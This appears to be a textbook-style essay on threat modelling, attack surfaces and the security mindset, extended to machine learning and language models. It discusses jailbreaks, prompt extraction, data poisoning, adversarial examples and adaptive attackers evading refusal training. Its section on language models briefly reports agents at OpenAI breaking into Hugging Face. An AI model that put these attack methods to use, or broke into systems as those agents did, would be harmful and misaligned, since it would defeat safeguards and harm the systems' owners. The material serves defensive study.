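# Computer-security thinking applied to AI: threat modelling, attack surfaces and the security mindset

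## Threat models and attack surfaces in computer security

Computer security is the branch of computing that deals with people who try to misuse computer systems, such as thieves who want data or saboteurs who want to shut a machine down. Practitioners plan for these attackers in advance by writing a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and what that attacker knows and can do. They also map the system's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker can put something into the system, get something out of it or alter it. And they look for the assumptions behind any claim that the system is safe. Researchers have since applied these methods to machine learning, especially to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the methods go back to a handful of texts from between 1975 and 2011.

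In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds: an intruder reads information without permission, changes it, or prevents authorized users from using it, for example by firing a bullet into the computer. A secure system has to prevent all such violations, and nobody can prove that it does without showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use reveals little about whether a system is secure, because ordinary users seldom try to do what they aren't permitted to do. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues observe in *Threat Modeling*, a Microsoft article, that engineers might dismiss a fault with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at random, but an attacker who knows of it can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

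### The basic terms

A small web shop's assets are the things its owner would mind losing: customers' names and addresses, order records, revenue, and the shop's ability to stay open. An adversary, or attacker, is anyone who might go after these assets, such as a competitor, a dealer in stolen card numbers or a clerk with a grudge. A vulnerability is a weakness an adversary can use, such as a page that displays an order to anyone who types in its number. An attack is the series of steps an adversary takes to exploit a vulnerability.

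The word "threat" has two meanings in computer security. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on a system. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, adopted a definition of a threat as an adversary with the motive and ability to exploit a vulnerability. If someone might steal an address list, the threat is the theft under the first definition and the thief under the second. Threat modelling mostly uses the first definition and calls the people "adversaries" or "attackers".

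Risk combines how likely a threat is to come true with how much harm it would do. A rival will almost certainly copy the shop's public price list, but this would do almost no harm. It is up to the shop's owner to decide how much risk is tolerable, and Hernan and colleagues warn that engineers find this harder to judge the further they are from the customer.

### Four questions about a web shop

Threat modelling means using a simplified model of a system to find its security problems. The model lets a team find problems in things it has not built yet (Shostack, *Threat Modeling*). *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions. A team asks "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?", then what it will do about the problems and whether it has done the job well. Many people replace the first question with "What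 are we building?" Shostack dislikes the change because it suggests that a team must analyse the whole system every time, including finished parts that are hard to change.

Teams usually answer the first question with a data-flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: interactors (people and outside systems that send or receive data), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and data flows (one-way arrows for data in motion). For security work, Hernan and colleagues add a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reports that some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant, and that the new edition of Shostack's textbook says only "boundary".

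A first diagram of the shop might show a shopper, a web application and a database that stores the orders. Hernan and colleagues would consider it incomplete, because data that enters a database and never leaves is a sign that somebody is missing from the diagram. Here, the missing person is the clerk who packs the orders and updates the prices. The diagram should also include the outside payment company that charges the customers' cards.

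```
Shopper          <-- : -->
Payment company  <-- : -->   Web application  <-->  Database
Warehouse clerk  <-- : -->
                     :
               trust boundary
```

Each double arrow stands for two data flows, one in each direction, so the shop has eight flows, six of which cross the boundary. The clerk is outside the boundary despite being an employee, because a thief may be using the clerk's laptop. The shopper's browser is also outside it. An attacker can send the web application any request without using the shop's own pages. If the browser sends the price with the order, a shopper can change the price, so the web application must look it up in the database.

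To answer the second question, what can go wrong, Microsoft's engineers use a checklist that Kohnfelder and Garg introduced under the acronym STRIDE. Each of its six categories is the violation of one property that a secure system should have. The definitions below follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007).

| Threat | Definition | Property it violates | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating someone or something | Authentication | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password |
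| Tampering | Modifying data or code | Integrity | A shopper alters the price in an order |
| Repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having placed an order, and the shop has no record to the contrary |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people without authorisation to see it | Confidentiality | An order page displays a stranger's address |
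| Denial of service | Denying or degrading service to users | Availability | A flood of requests keeps shoppers out on the day of a sale |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining capabilities without authorisation | Authorisation | A shopper acquires the clerk's power to set prices |

The team then goes through the diagram element by element. In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, a process is open to all six threats, a data flow or data store to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and an interactor to spoofing and repudiation. For the shop this gives 39 entries: 24 for the eight flows, three for the database, six for the web application and six for the three interactors. The work is dull, but it keeps the threat model from covering only what its makers happen to remember that day. Shostack recalls that Microsoft used to ask its teams simply to brainstorm, and found that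 this went a lot better with some structure.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap a good deal. For example, someone who has elevated his privileges may well then tamper with data. Practitioners also differ over flows that never cross a boundary, such as the two between the shop's web application and its database. A strict theorist would skip them, reasoning that both ends are trustworthy. Hernan and colleagues would spend some time on them, though less than on the exposed flows, because the diagram may be wrong (the database may sit on another machine) or may become wrong later.

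Shostack lists four answers to the third question, all from general risk management. A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The shop can mitigate password guessing by locking an account after ten wrong attempts. It can eliminate the risk of leaking its customers' dates of birth by never asking for them. It transfers much of the risk of holding card numbers by leaving them to the payment company. It can accept the risk that someone copies its price list.

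The fourth question is the hardest to answer well. Shostack first meant it as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram and had found some threats. He now also looks at later evidence, such as whether penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, report fewer or milder problems than before. Hernan and colleagues admit that there are no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model, and that a finished STRIDE analysis does not prove a system is secure. Several parts that each resist spoofing may be open to it once they are combined. Threats often appear when parts are connected, because the connection breaks an assumption on which one of them depended. For example, a system whose designers never meant it for the internet acquires new problems when someone connects it.

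### Attack trees

STRIDE starts from the parts of a system. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier proposed a notation that starts from what the attacker wants. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches below, each of which can branch again. His example is a physical safe, here somewhat shortened:

- Open the safe
  - Pick the lock
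  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it opens easily later
  - Learn the combination
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from someone who knows it
      - Bribe that person
      - Threaten that person
      - Eavesdrop: get the person to say the combination AND listen in

Nearly all of these are OR nodes, where any one of the branches below is enough. Eavesdropping is an AND node, where the attacker needs every branch. Once the analyst has given each outermost branch a value, the values of the rest follow. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. Costs work in a similar way:

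cost of an OR node = the smallest of its branches' costs

cost of an AND node = the sum of its branches' costs

The arithmetic is useful for judging a countermeasure. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to make threats for that amount. The raise adds $60,000 to the cost of a bribe but only $40,000 to the cost of opening the safe, and a further raise would add nothing to the latter.

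The branches that matter in an attack tree depend on the attacker. Organised criminals will spend heavily and risk prison, whereas graduate students who study a system for fun rarely use blackmail. Schneier complained that "security" means little until somebody asks "Secure from whom?" An attack tree therefore needs a description of the attacker.

Schneier also drew an attack tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. PGP users often argued about whether keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The tree showed that the choice hardly mattered, because planting a program that records the victim's keystrokes is far easier than breaking the encryption at either length. A tree can also reveal assumptions. PGP's security, for example, might depend on the assumption that nobody can bribe its programmers. A tree can't include an attack that nobody has thought of, so Schneier recommends passing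 the draft to other people, over several months if necessary. He notes that the work takes practice and a certain mindset, which he later called the security mindset.

### The attack surface and its measurement

Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, expected some flaws to survive every review. He argued that code that is perfect today is perfect only by today's standards. Integer-overflow attacks, for example, had become popular, though hardly anyone had heard of them four years earlier. Engineers can still reduce how much of the code an attacker can reach. Howard's *Attack Surface* defines an application's attack surface as the union of "code, interfaces, services, protocols, and practices available to all users", with particular emphasis on what people can reach without logging in. Reducing it means running less code by default, letting fewer untrusted users reach the code that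 does run, and limiting the damage if one of them exploits it.

A flaw from early 2004 shows how switching off a feature by default can reduce the attack surface. The flaw was in an old encryption protocol that few people still needed. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 both contained the faulty code, but Microsoft had switched the protocol off in Server 2003, so that system was not vulnerable by default. Windows 2000 web servers that used encryption had the protocol switched on and urgently needed the fix.

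Howard (2003) also tried to measure attack surface. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* lists 17 features of Windows that attackers look for, such as open network sockets and an enabled guest account, and weights each from 0.1 (low threat) to 1.0 (severe threat). Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. Turning on the firewall lowered Windows XP's score from 189.5 to 124.4. Howard cautioned that these figures measure exposure, not whether the exposed code has flaws, so a system with a high score may still be well defended. A manufacturer could also cheat by routing several functions through an opening that is counted only once. Howard, Pincus and Wing then restricted the claim further, arguing that one version of a system can count as more secure than another only with respect to a fixed list of dimensions, and only if both face the same threat model.

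Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, replaced the list of Windows features with a definition meant for software in general. An attacker, as Manadhata and Wing describe the matter, connects to a system through its channels (network sockets, for instance), invokes its methods (the functions it offers) and sends data items in or gets them out. The attack surface has three corresponding parts:

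- the entry points and exit points, which are the methods through which data comes into the system or leaves it;
- the channels;
- the untrusted data items, which are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that an attacker can write and the system later reads, or the other way round.

The items do not all count equally. Each contributes according to a ratio:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

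A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights an attacker must acquire to call it. Adding up the contributions separately for methods, channels and data gives three totals. In the web shop, a search page that anyone can use and that runs with an administrator's privileges would contribute a lot. The same page behind the clerk's login would contribute less, because an attacker would first have to get the clerk's password. Product reviews are the shop's clearest example of untrusted data items, because strangers write them and the web application later reads them from its own database, inside the trust boundary.

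The theorem behind the metric, as summarised in Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, is that a larger attack surface leads to more potential attacks by the same attacker. Because the theorem concerns potential attacks, a large surface of careful code may still suffer fewer break-ins than a small surface of careless code. It also assumes the same attacker, so a comparison between two systems no longer holds if one of them attracts more capable attackers.

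### Principles of design

Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the attacker knows the system's design. It generalizes Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 requirement that a military cipher remain secure even if the enemy obtains the apparatus, so long as the enemy does not have the key. Saltzer and Schroeder call the same rule open design and give practical reasons for it. Nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, but a password or key is small and specific, so it is easier to protect. When only the key is secret, any number of reviewers can also examine the mechanism without weakening it.

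Two more of their principles recur often in later work on AI. One, least privilege, is the rule that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. It limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Howard gives the example of a 2004 flaw in Crystal Reports, a program for producing business reports, that let attackers read and delete files. Where the program ran under a low-privilege account, they could read files but not delete them. Howard still considered it a bad flaw, because the readable files could help an attacker crack passwords.

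Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone wrongly left off a list of permitted users complains, and the designer quickly corrects it. If the system instead admits everyone except those on a list of banned users, an omission lets in someone who should be kept out, and in normal use nobody may ever notice.

The remaining five are economy of mechanism (keep the design small enough to inspect line by line), complete mediation (check every access), separation of privilege (require two keys, so that stealing one is not enough), least common mechanism (have users share as little machinery as possible) and psychological acceptability (make the safe way to use the system the easy one). Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings rather than laws, so a violation means someone should look closely at that part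 of the design.

They had more reservations about another idea, the work factor, which compares the effort needed to defeat a protection with the attacker's resources. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough against an intruder who types them in one at a time, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under half a second. This calculation works for guessing, but the best way to defeat most protections is to look for a mistake in the program, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

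### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds one to the text and repeats the calculation. The result depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which no programmer writes by hand. Instead, a training algorithm compares the model's predictions with a huge amount of real text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. An engineer can look up any weight but can't tell by reading the weights what the model will do with a given input, so the line-by-line inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended has no direct counterpart.

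Developers follow this with smaller rounds of training. In the part called safety fine-tuning, they adjust the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests and answers the others. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, whereas the web shop's password check is a rule in program code that turns away everyone without a password unless the code has a flaw. A fine-tuned model refuses most of what its developer forbids, but it may still answer a forbidden request that is worded differently.

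The prompt is the text someone gives the model to work on. The context is everything the model has to work from at that moment, which can include instructions from the company running the service, the conversation so far, and documents or web pages that other software has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text.

A model by itself produces only text. Developers can connect it to tools, such as email, a browser or a program that runs code. When the model's output is a tool request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. A language model connected to such tools is an agent, and each tool adds data flows to the diagram, many of which cross a boundary. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share models. Shostack + Friends Blog attributes the break-in partly to OpenAI's failure to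 consider how to make its boundaries work.

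## The security mindset: questioning assumptions as well as blocking attacks

Threat modelling works better when the people doing it already tend to look for what could go wrong. Schneier gave an example of this tendency in *The Security Mindset* (2008). He and a friend had opened an ant farm, a children's kit for watching ants dig tunnels, and found a card inside instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company posted the ants there. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address, including that of someone who didn't want them.

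Schneier says that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how someone could make it fail. He applied the second kind of thinking to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought of painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police. The liquid identifies whoever bought the bottle, so it proves ownership only if buyers never paint other people's belongings.

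Several readers objected in the comments beneath the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. One gave the example of an engineer who picks a bolt that will break before the expensive casting it holds together. Pat Cahalan replied that engineers mostly study failures that nobody intends, such as floods and lightning strikes, whereas security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that unintended failures are often far more common, so in practice it may be wiser to listen to the engineer.

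### Harmless failures

Schneier didn't mention any damage from a tube of unwanted ants. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took up this point in a Princeton CITP blog post, *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. He uses "harmless failures" for cases where an attacker can make a system do something odd that causes no direct harm. Security people dislike these failures anyway, because an attacker can sometimes combine several into a serious attack.

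His example is the email address donotreply@donotreply.com, which companies often gave as the sender of automatic messages, such as notices of flight delays, assuming that any reply would go nowhere. But donotreply.com was an ordinary domain that anyone could register, and a Seattle programmer named Chet Faliszek had done so. He received customers' replies, along with "bounces", the automatic notices that a message has failed to arrive. Some bounces included the original message, so Faliszek ended up with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. According to the consumer-news site Consumerist, he mostly gave up warning the companies because they kept threatening to sue him for having their documents.

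Felten describes two ways the companies could have avoided this. They could have thought hard about what mail might reach the address and realised that some of it would be sensitive. Or they could have declined to use a domain they didn't control, without having to work out what might go wrong. The second approach would have protected even a company that had never heard of bounces. One commenter on the Princeton CITP post was surprised that so few people knew of RFC 2606, an internet standards document that reserves endings such as ".invalid" so that nobody can register them.

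However, fixing every harmless failure costs money, and a business may sensibly leave some alone. In an example from Schneier's essay, a student in a computer-security course at the University of Washington had collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. She worked out how a thief might exploit this, then asked whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax.

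A dealership might do better not to check the identity of customers collecting their cars. Suppose it returns 20,000 cars a year and each check takes a minute of an employee's time, at $30 an hour. The checks then cost $10,000 a year. If they would prevent the theft of one $30,000 car every ten years, they save only $3,000 a year, so the dealership is better off accepting the thefts. Card companies make a similar calculation when they allow small purchases without a PIN.

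Schneier did not claim that the dealership was wrong. The answer depends on factors such as its liability and insurance, which he regards as a matter for specialists. The security mindset prompts someone to ask the question. The dealership's calculation also holds only if thieves keep coming at the old rate, and they may come more often once the trick becomes widely known. It only works for losses that money can make good, such as a stolen car, and not for harms such as the leak of a medical record, which can't be made private again.

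### Ordinary paranoia and the removal of assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divided the security mindset into two skills in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. He wrote it with advanced AI in mind, but most of the dialogue concerns ordinary software. The researcher Quintin Pope disputes extending security thinking to advanced AI.

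Coral starts from the point that Hernan and colleagues made about one-in-a-billion faults, which an attacker can trigger on purpose, and takes a more extreme case. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. The share of bad inputs is then

10^100 ÷ 10^2400 = 10^−2300

The program could receive a billion random inputs a second until the end of the universe without getting a bad one, but an attacker might find one. Coral thinks the attacker's intelligence matters less than the fact that something is selecting for strange inputs. A program with no bad inputs would be safe from even the cleverest attacker.

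Yudkowsky uses the term "ordinary paranoia" for imagining attacks, including strange ones, and blocking each of them. He thinks many programmers can do this. The rarer skill is to examine the safety argument, the chain of claims and assumptions behind the conclusion that a system is safe, and to redesign the system so that the argument needs fewer assumptions.

His main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so moves it to a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting it as well and hiding the key somewhere else, so the attacker has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't encrypt the key too, hide the key to that key, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. Amber feels this would be silly but can't say why.

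The trouble is that the keys are not independent. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of finding each key, and finding one didn't help with the others, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But an attacker who has found two hidden keys has probably discovered a way to read the disk directly, and can read the other five in the same way. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that such a flaw exists and the attacker finds it. Then

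chance of losing all seven keys ≥ chance of a flaw that exposes the whole disk = 1/20

and this remains true however many keys the programmer adds. The extra keys may even make matters worse, because each hiding place needs its own code and the flaw may be in that code. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to require two keys therefore helps only where stealing one doesn't make it much easier to steal the other, for example where two people hold them.

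Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string that is easy to calculate from the password but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file finds only hashes, and typing one into the login page doesn't work because the computer would hash it again. The computer could always reconstruct the passwords with Amber's keys, so an attacker might trick it into doing so. Once the computer stores only hashes, the safety argument no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

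Other assumptions remain, such as that no one will choose "password" as a password and that no attacker will read the computer's memory just after a user has typed one in. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function turns out to have a weakness. She would also "salt" the hashes by adding a different random string to each password before hashing it. Without salt, a thief can hash a common password once and compare the result with every account in the file.

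Coral accepts having several lines of defence, but she wants one of them to be strong enough by itself. She warns against the amateur who invents twenty codes and applies them one after another, believing that nobody could break them all. She expects an intern at the NSA, the American intelligence agency that specialises in codes, to break all twenty in an afternoon. She also admits that two true assumptions are better than a single false one, so a shorter safety argument is not always better.

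### Writing down a safety argument

Yudkowsky suggests an exercise for finding hidden assumptions, though Coral calls it a wild guess at how to train the skill. Someone writes down why they believe a system is secure, using only neutral statements of fact. "Nobody can guess the password" won't do, because it merely states that the attacker fails. "The password is too hard to guess" is no better, since "too hard" depends on what the writer wants. Coral eventually arrives at two statements:

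- every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means that a guesser faces the equivalent of at least 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) equally likely possibilities;
- no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

Together they give an attacker a chance of at most about one in 1,100. Coral breaks the limit of a trillion guesses down into three assumptions: the system rejects guesses less than one second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month of 30 days has about 2.6 million seconds, so the total comes to roughly 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion.

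Writing the argument out shows that it also depends on an assumption that isn't on the list, namely that every guess goes through the login page, where the one-second limit applies. A thief who has copied the file of hashes can test guesses on another computer without that limit. At a billion guesses a second, trying all 1.1 quadrillion would take about 13 days. The hashes protect users from a stolen file only if the passwords are long or each guess is slow, so designers use deliberately slow hash functions for passwords.

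### One skill or two, and whether anyone can teach it

Amber is never quite convinced that there are two skills. She thinks hashing the passwords is a cleverer idea than hiding the keys, but not a different kind of idea. Coral replies that real-world categories are often fuzzy, but that the two ideas still look to her like products of different thinking. The only evidence in MIRI's dialogue is examples, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that the division is his own. An engineer commenting on Felten's post made a related objection, saying that he already models every failure as a deliberate attack, even where there is no attacker, because that is the best way to build a reliable system.

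*Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) bears on the question indirectly. The researchers analysed an assignment given to 75 students in a security course at New York University. Each student wrote a program to enforce file permissions, and a week later wrote attacks on everyone's programs. The researchers ran 325 usable attacks against 61 working defences. Students who had written good defences also tended to write good attacks, but those who wrote good attacks did not tend to have written good defences.

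This is roughly what one would expect if defending takes more than the ability to imagine attacks. But it is weak support, because the study found correlations in a single class and did not measure whether anyone removed assumptions. One of the attacks may be better evidence. Many students wrote their programs on the assumption that only one file would be open at a time, and an attack that opened several files broke a large number of these programs. Hooshangi and colleagues found that attacks on a specific type of error like this one were much more powerful than attacks that tested one feature of the program.

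It is also uncertain whether anyone can teach the mindset. Schneier suspected that cryptography or safecracking is far easier to teach than the mindset. He was therefore interested in the University of Washington course where Tadayoshi Kohno had his students publish security reviews of everyday things such as pill boxes and traffic lights. Kohno and his colleague Franziska Roesner have kept developing such exercises, and their *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules* describes homework that combines practice in the security mindset with science fiction. To find out whether such homework works, someone would have to compare how many flaws these students find with how many similar students find without having done it.

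More recent research leaves this question open. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, watched 15 undergraduates spend an hour securing a simple adventure game against cheats while thinking aloud. Thirteen had never taken a security-related course. Some nevertheless saw that the game's passcodes would be hard to protect from a cheat who could read the program, which is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. The researchers found the students' security thinking incomplete and inconsistent, but concluded that they had the foundations for it. But they had told the students to expect cheats, so the study can't show whether any would have thought of cheats unprompted. Schneier considers this kind of noticing most important.

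Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 professionals who strongly believed they had the mindset. The researchers identified three parts: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether the flaws matter in a wider context. The last part would include deciding whether the dealership should bother to check identities. Some participants also described drawbacks, such as strain on their mental health and relationships. Because the researchers chose people who already identified with the mindset, the interviews provide a good deal of evidence about how these people see themselves but little about whether they build more secure systems.

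A team can write down its assumptions without settling any of this, whether or not anyone on it has a special talent. Other people can then check the result.

### A refusal test written as assumptions

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to a new language model. The model refuses them all, and the developer concludes that it is "safe" to release. By Coral's standard, "safe" is too vague because it depends on what the developer wants. A more factual conclusion would be that the released model will not give anyone instructions for making a weapon. The developer needs at least four assumptions to draw that conclusion from the test result. One concerns the grader, the person or program that decides which answers count as refusals.

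| Assumption | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| The harmful requests that users send will resemble the 1,000 test prompts | People who have not seen the test write their own requests, perhaps in another language or with an innocent-sounding purpose, and the model answers some of them |
| If the model refuses a request in the first message, it also refuses it later in a conversation | The model refuses at first but complies after ten messages on related subjects |
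| The answers that the grader marked as refusals contain no forbidden instructions | A chemist rereads the answers and finds one that begins with an apology and then gives the instructions |
| The model behaves in the released product as it did in the test | The model answers some of the same prompts after the company has added its own instructions, a web search or another round of training |

Even if the last three assumptions are true, the test shows less than it seems to. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests that users will send. If none of them produces a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If users send 100,000 harmful requests a day, that still allows up to about 300 harmful answers a day. The developer might accept that many rude jokes, much as the dealership accepts an occasional theft, but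 even one answer with instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people may be too many.

The 0.3% also applies only to requests that resemble the sample. An adaptive attacker knows how the model's safeguards work and designs prompts to get round them, rather than drawing requests at random. This attacker is like Coral's adversary, who searches for the rare bad input among 10^2400 possible ones.

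The developer could add a second model to check the first one's answers. This helps if the two make different mistakes, but if the same disguised wording fools both, they fail together, as the seven keys do.

Sometimes the developer can remove an assumption instead. The web shop might add a chatbot that can look up any order in the database, and train it to discuss only the current customer's orders. The shop then has to assume that no wording will get round the training. If the software around the chatbot instead fetches only the logged-in customer's orders, the chatbot can't reveal anyone else's, whatever the customer types. The shop still relies on its login page and on that software, but engineers can inspect both. This works because the orders are stored outside the model. Changing database permissions can't remove what a model has learned about chemistry, because that knowledge is in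 its weights.

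## Defining the attacker of a machine learning system

Schneier's question "Secure from whom?" takes longer to answer for a machine learning system than for a web shop. The shop's attackers send requests to a finished program. Attackers of a machine learning system can also change what it learns by slipping their own examples into its training data. Researchers now usually describe the attacker by goal (what they want), knowledge (what they can find out about the system) and capability (what they can alter).

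### Attacks on training and attacks on inputs

This way of describing attackers grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, noted that researchers often assume future data will resemble the training data. An adversary can make that assumption false on purpose. Barreno and his co-authors sorted attacks along three axes:

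- influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system for mistakes;
- specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack any input that will do, with many degrees in between;
- security violation: an integrity attack gets something bad accepted, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

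For a spam filter, the combinations look like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to accept one particular scam | Train the filter to reject one company's mail |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to accept some spam, no matter which | Train the filter to make so many mistakes that its owner switches it off |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find a wording that gets one particular scam through | Find messages from one sender that the filter wrongly rejects |
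| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any spam that the filter accepts | Find any messages that the filter misjudges |

In an availability attack on a spam filter, the spammer makes the filter reject genuine mail so that its owner switches it off and all the spam arrives. These attacks are easy to overlook because the spammer's gain from blocking genuine mail isn't obvious. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

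The three axes leave out what the attacker knows, which Barreno and colleagues discuss separately. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. An attacker with no idea how the filter separates good from bad might need a number of probes proportional to the number of possible inputs, while one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. Even a reply of "Request denied" helps the attacker, because it shows on which side of the filter's decision boundary an input fell.

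*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware detection on Android phones, builds on these axes to state its assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. It also adds privacy as a third kind of violation, which occurs when a system leaks confidential information about its users. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that knowledge concerns what an attacker can observe, while capability concerns what an attacker can alter. An employee who can read the spam filter's training messages has knowledge, and one who can add messages has a capability.

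### The NIST taxonomy

The American standards agency, NIST, publishes a taxonomy meant to unify the earlier schemes. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores things as a spam filter does, from generative AI, which produces text or images. It then classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens (training or use) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

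Attacks on predictive AI violate availability, integrity or privacy. For generative AI, the list also includes misuse, which means getting round a developer's safeguards against harmful use. Misuse doesn't fit the older categories well. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon is still running, has leaked nobody's records and has done what its user asked, but it can endanger people who have never used it.

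| Goal | Example from predictive AI | Example from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Inputs that cost the system unusual amounts of time or energy | Text that stops an assistant from doing its job |
| Integrity | Evasion: an altered input that the system misclassifies | Poisoned training data that make a model misbehave |
| Privacy | Membership inference: finding out whether someone's record was in the training data | Prompt extraction: obtaining the operator's hidden instructions |
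| Misuse | None listed | A jailbreak |

NIST's list excludes accidental failures and conventional break-ins, such as an attack on the server where a model runs, so a team that used only this list would miss some of the simplest ways into its system. The agency also warns that no one has a mathematical security proof for the widely used learning algorithms, of the kind that cryptographers have for some ciphers. Engineers adopt most defences because they seem to work. A claim that a model is robust, meaning that attackers can't easily make it go wrong, therefore depends heavily on which attackers its testers considered.

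### The standard formula for image classifiers

Much of the academic work has concentrated on one kind of attacker, whom a single formula describes. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "stop sign". The attacker makes a small change to the picture so that the label comes out wrong:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

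- x is the original picture, written as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels high and wide has 150,528 of them, three for each pixel.
- y is the correct label.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change, with one number to add to each number in x.
- f is the classifier, which gives every possible label a probability.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. With a common choice of L, the loss is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 4.6 when it is 1%.
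- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) the largest size allowed.

The formula contains all three parts of a threat model. L and y express the attacker's goal, ε limits their capability, and their knowledge is how much they can find out about f.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) state the attacker's aim more simply, as making the model give the wrong label. Most small changes to a picture leave the label as it was, so the label alone doesn't show the attacker which changes help. The loss moves a little with every change, and its gradient, a list of slopes with one for each number in the picture, shows which way to push each number to increase the loss.

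A simple example shows why small pushes can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction changes the total by

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 45

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by about 0.1. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights to calculate a bad input instead of waiting for one to occur.

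Researchers measure the size of δ in different ways, such as by the largest change to any single number or by how many numbers have changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for limiting that size. If the change is so large that a person no longer sees a stop sign, "stop sign" is no longer the correct label. People also often look at the same pictures as the machine, so they might notice heavy tampering.

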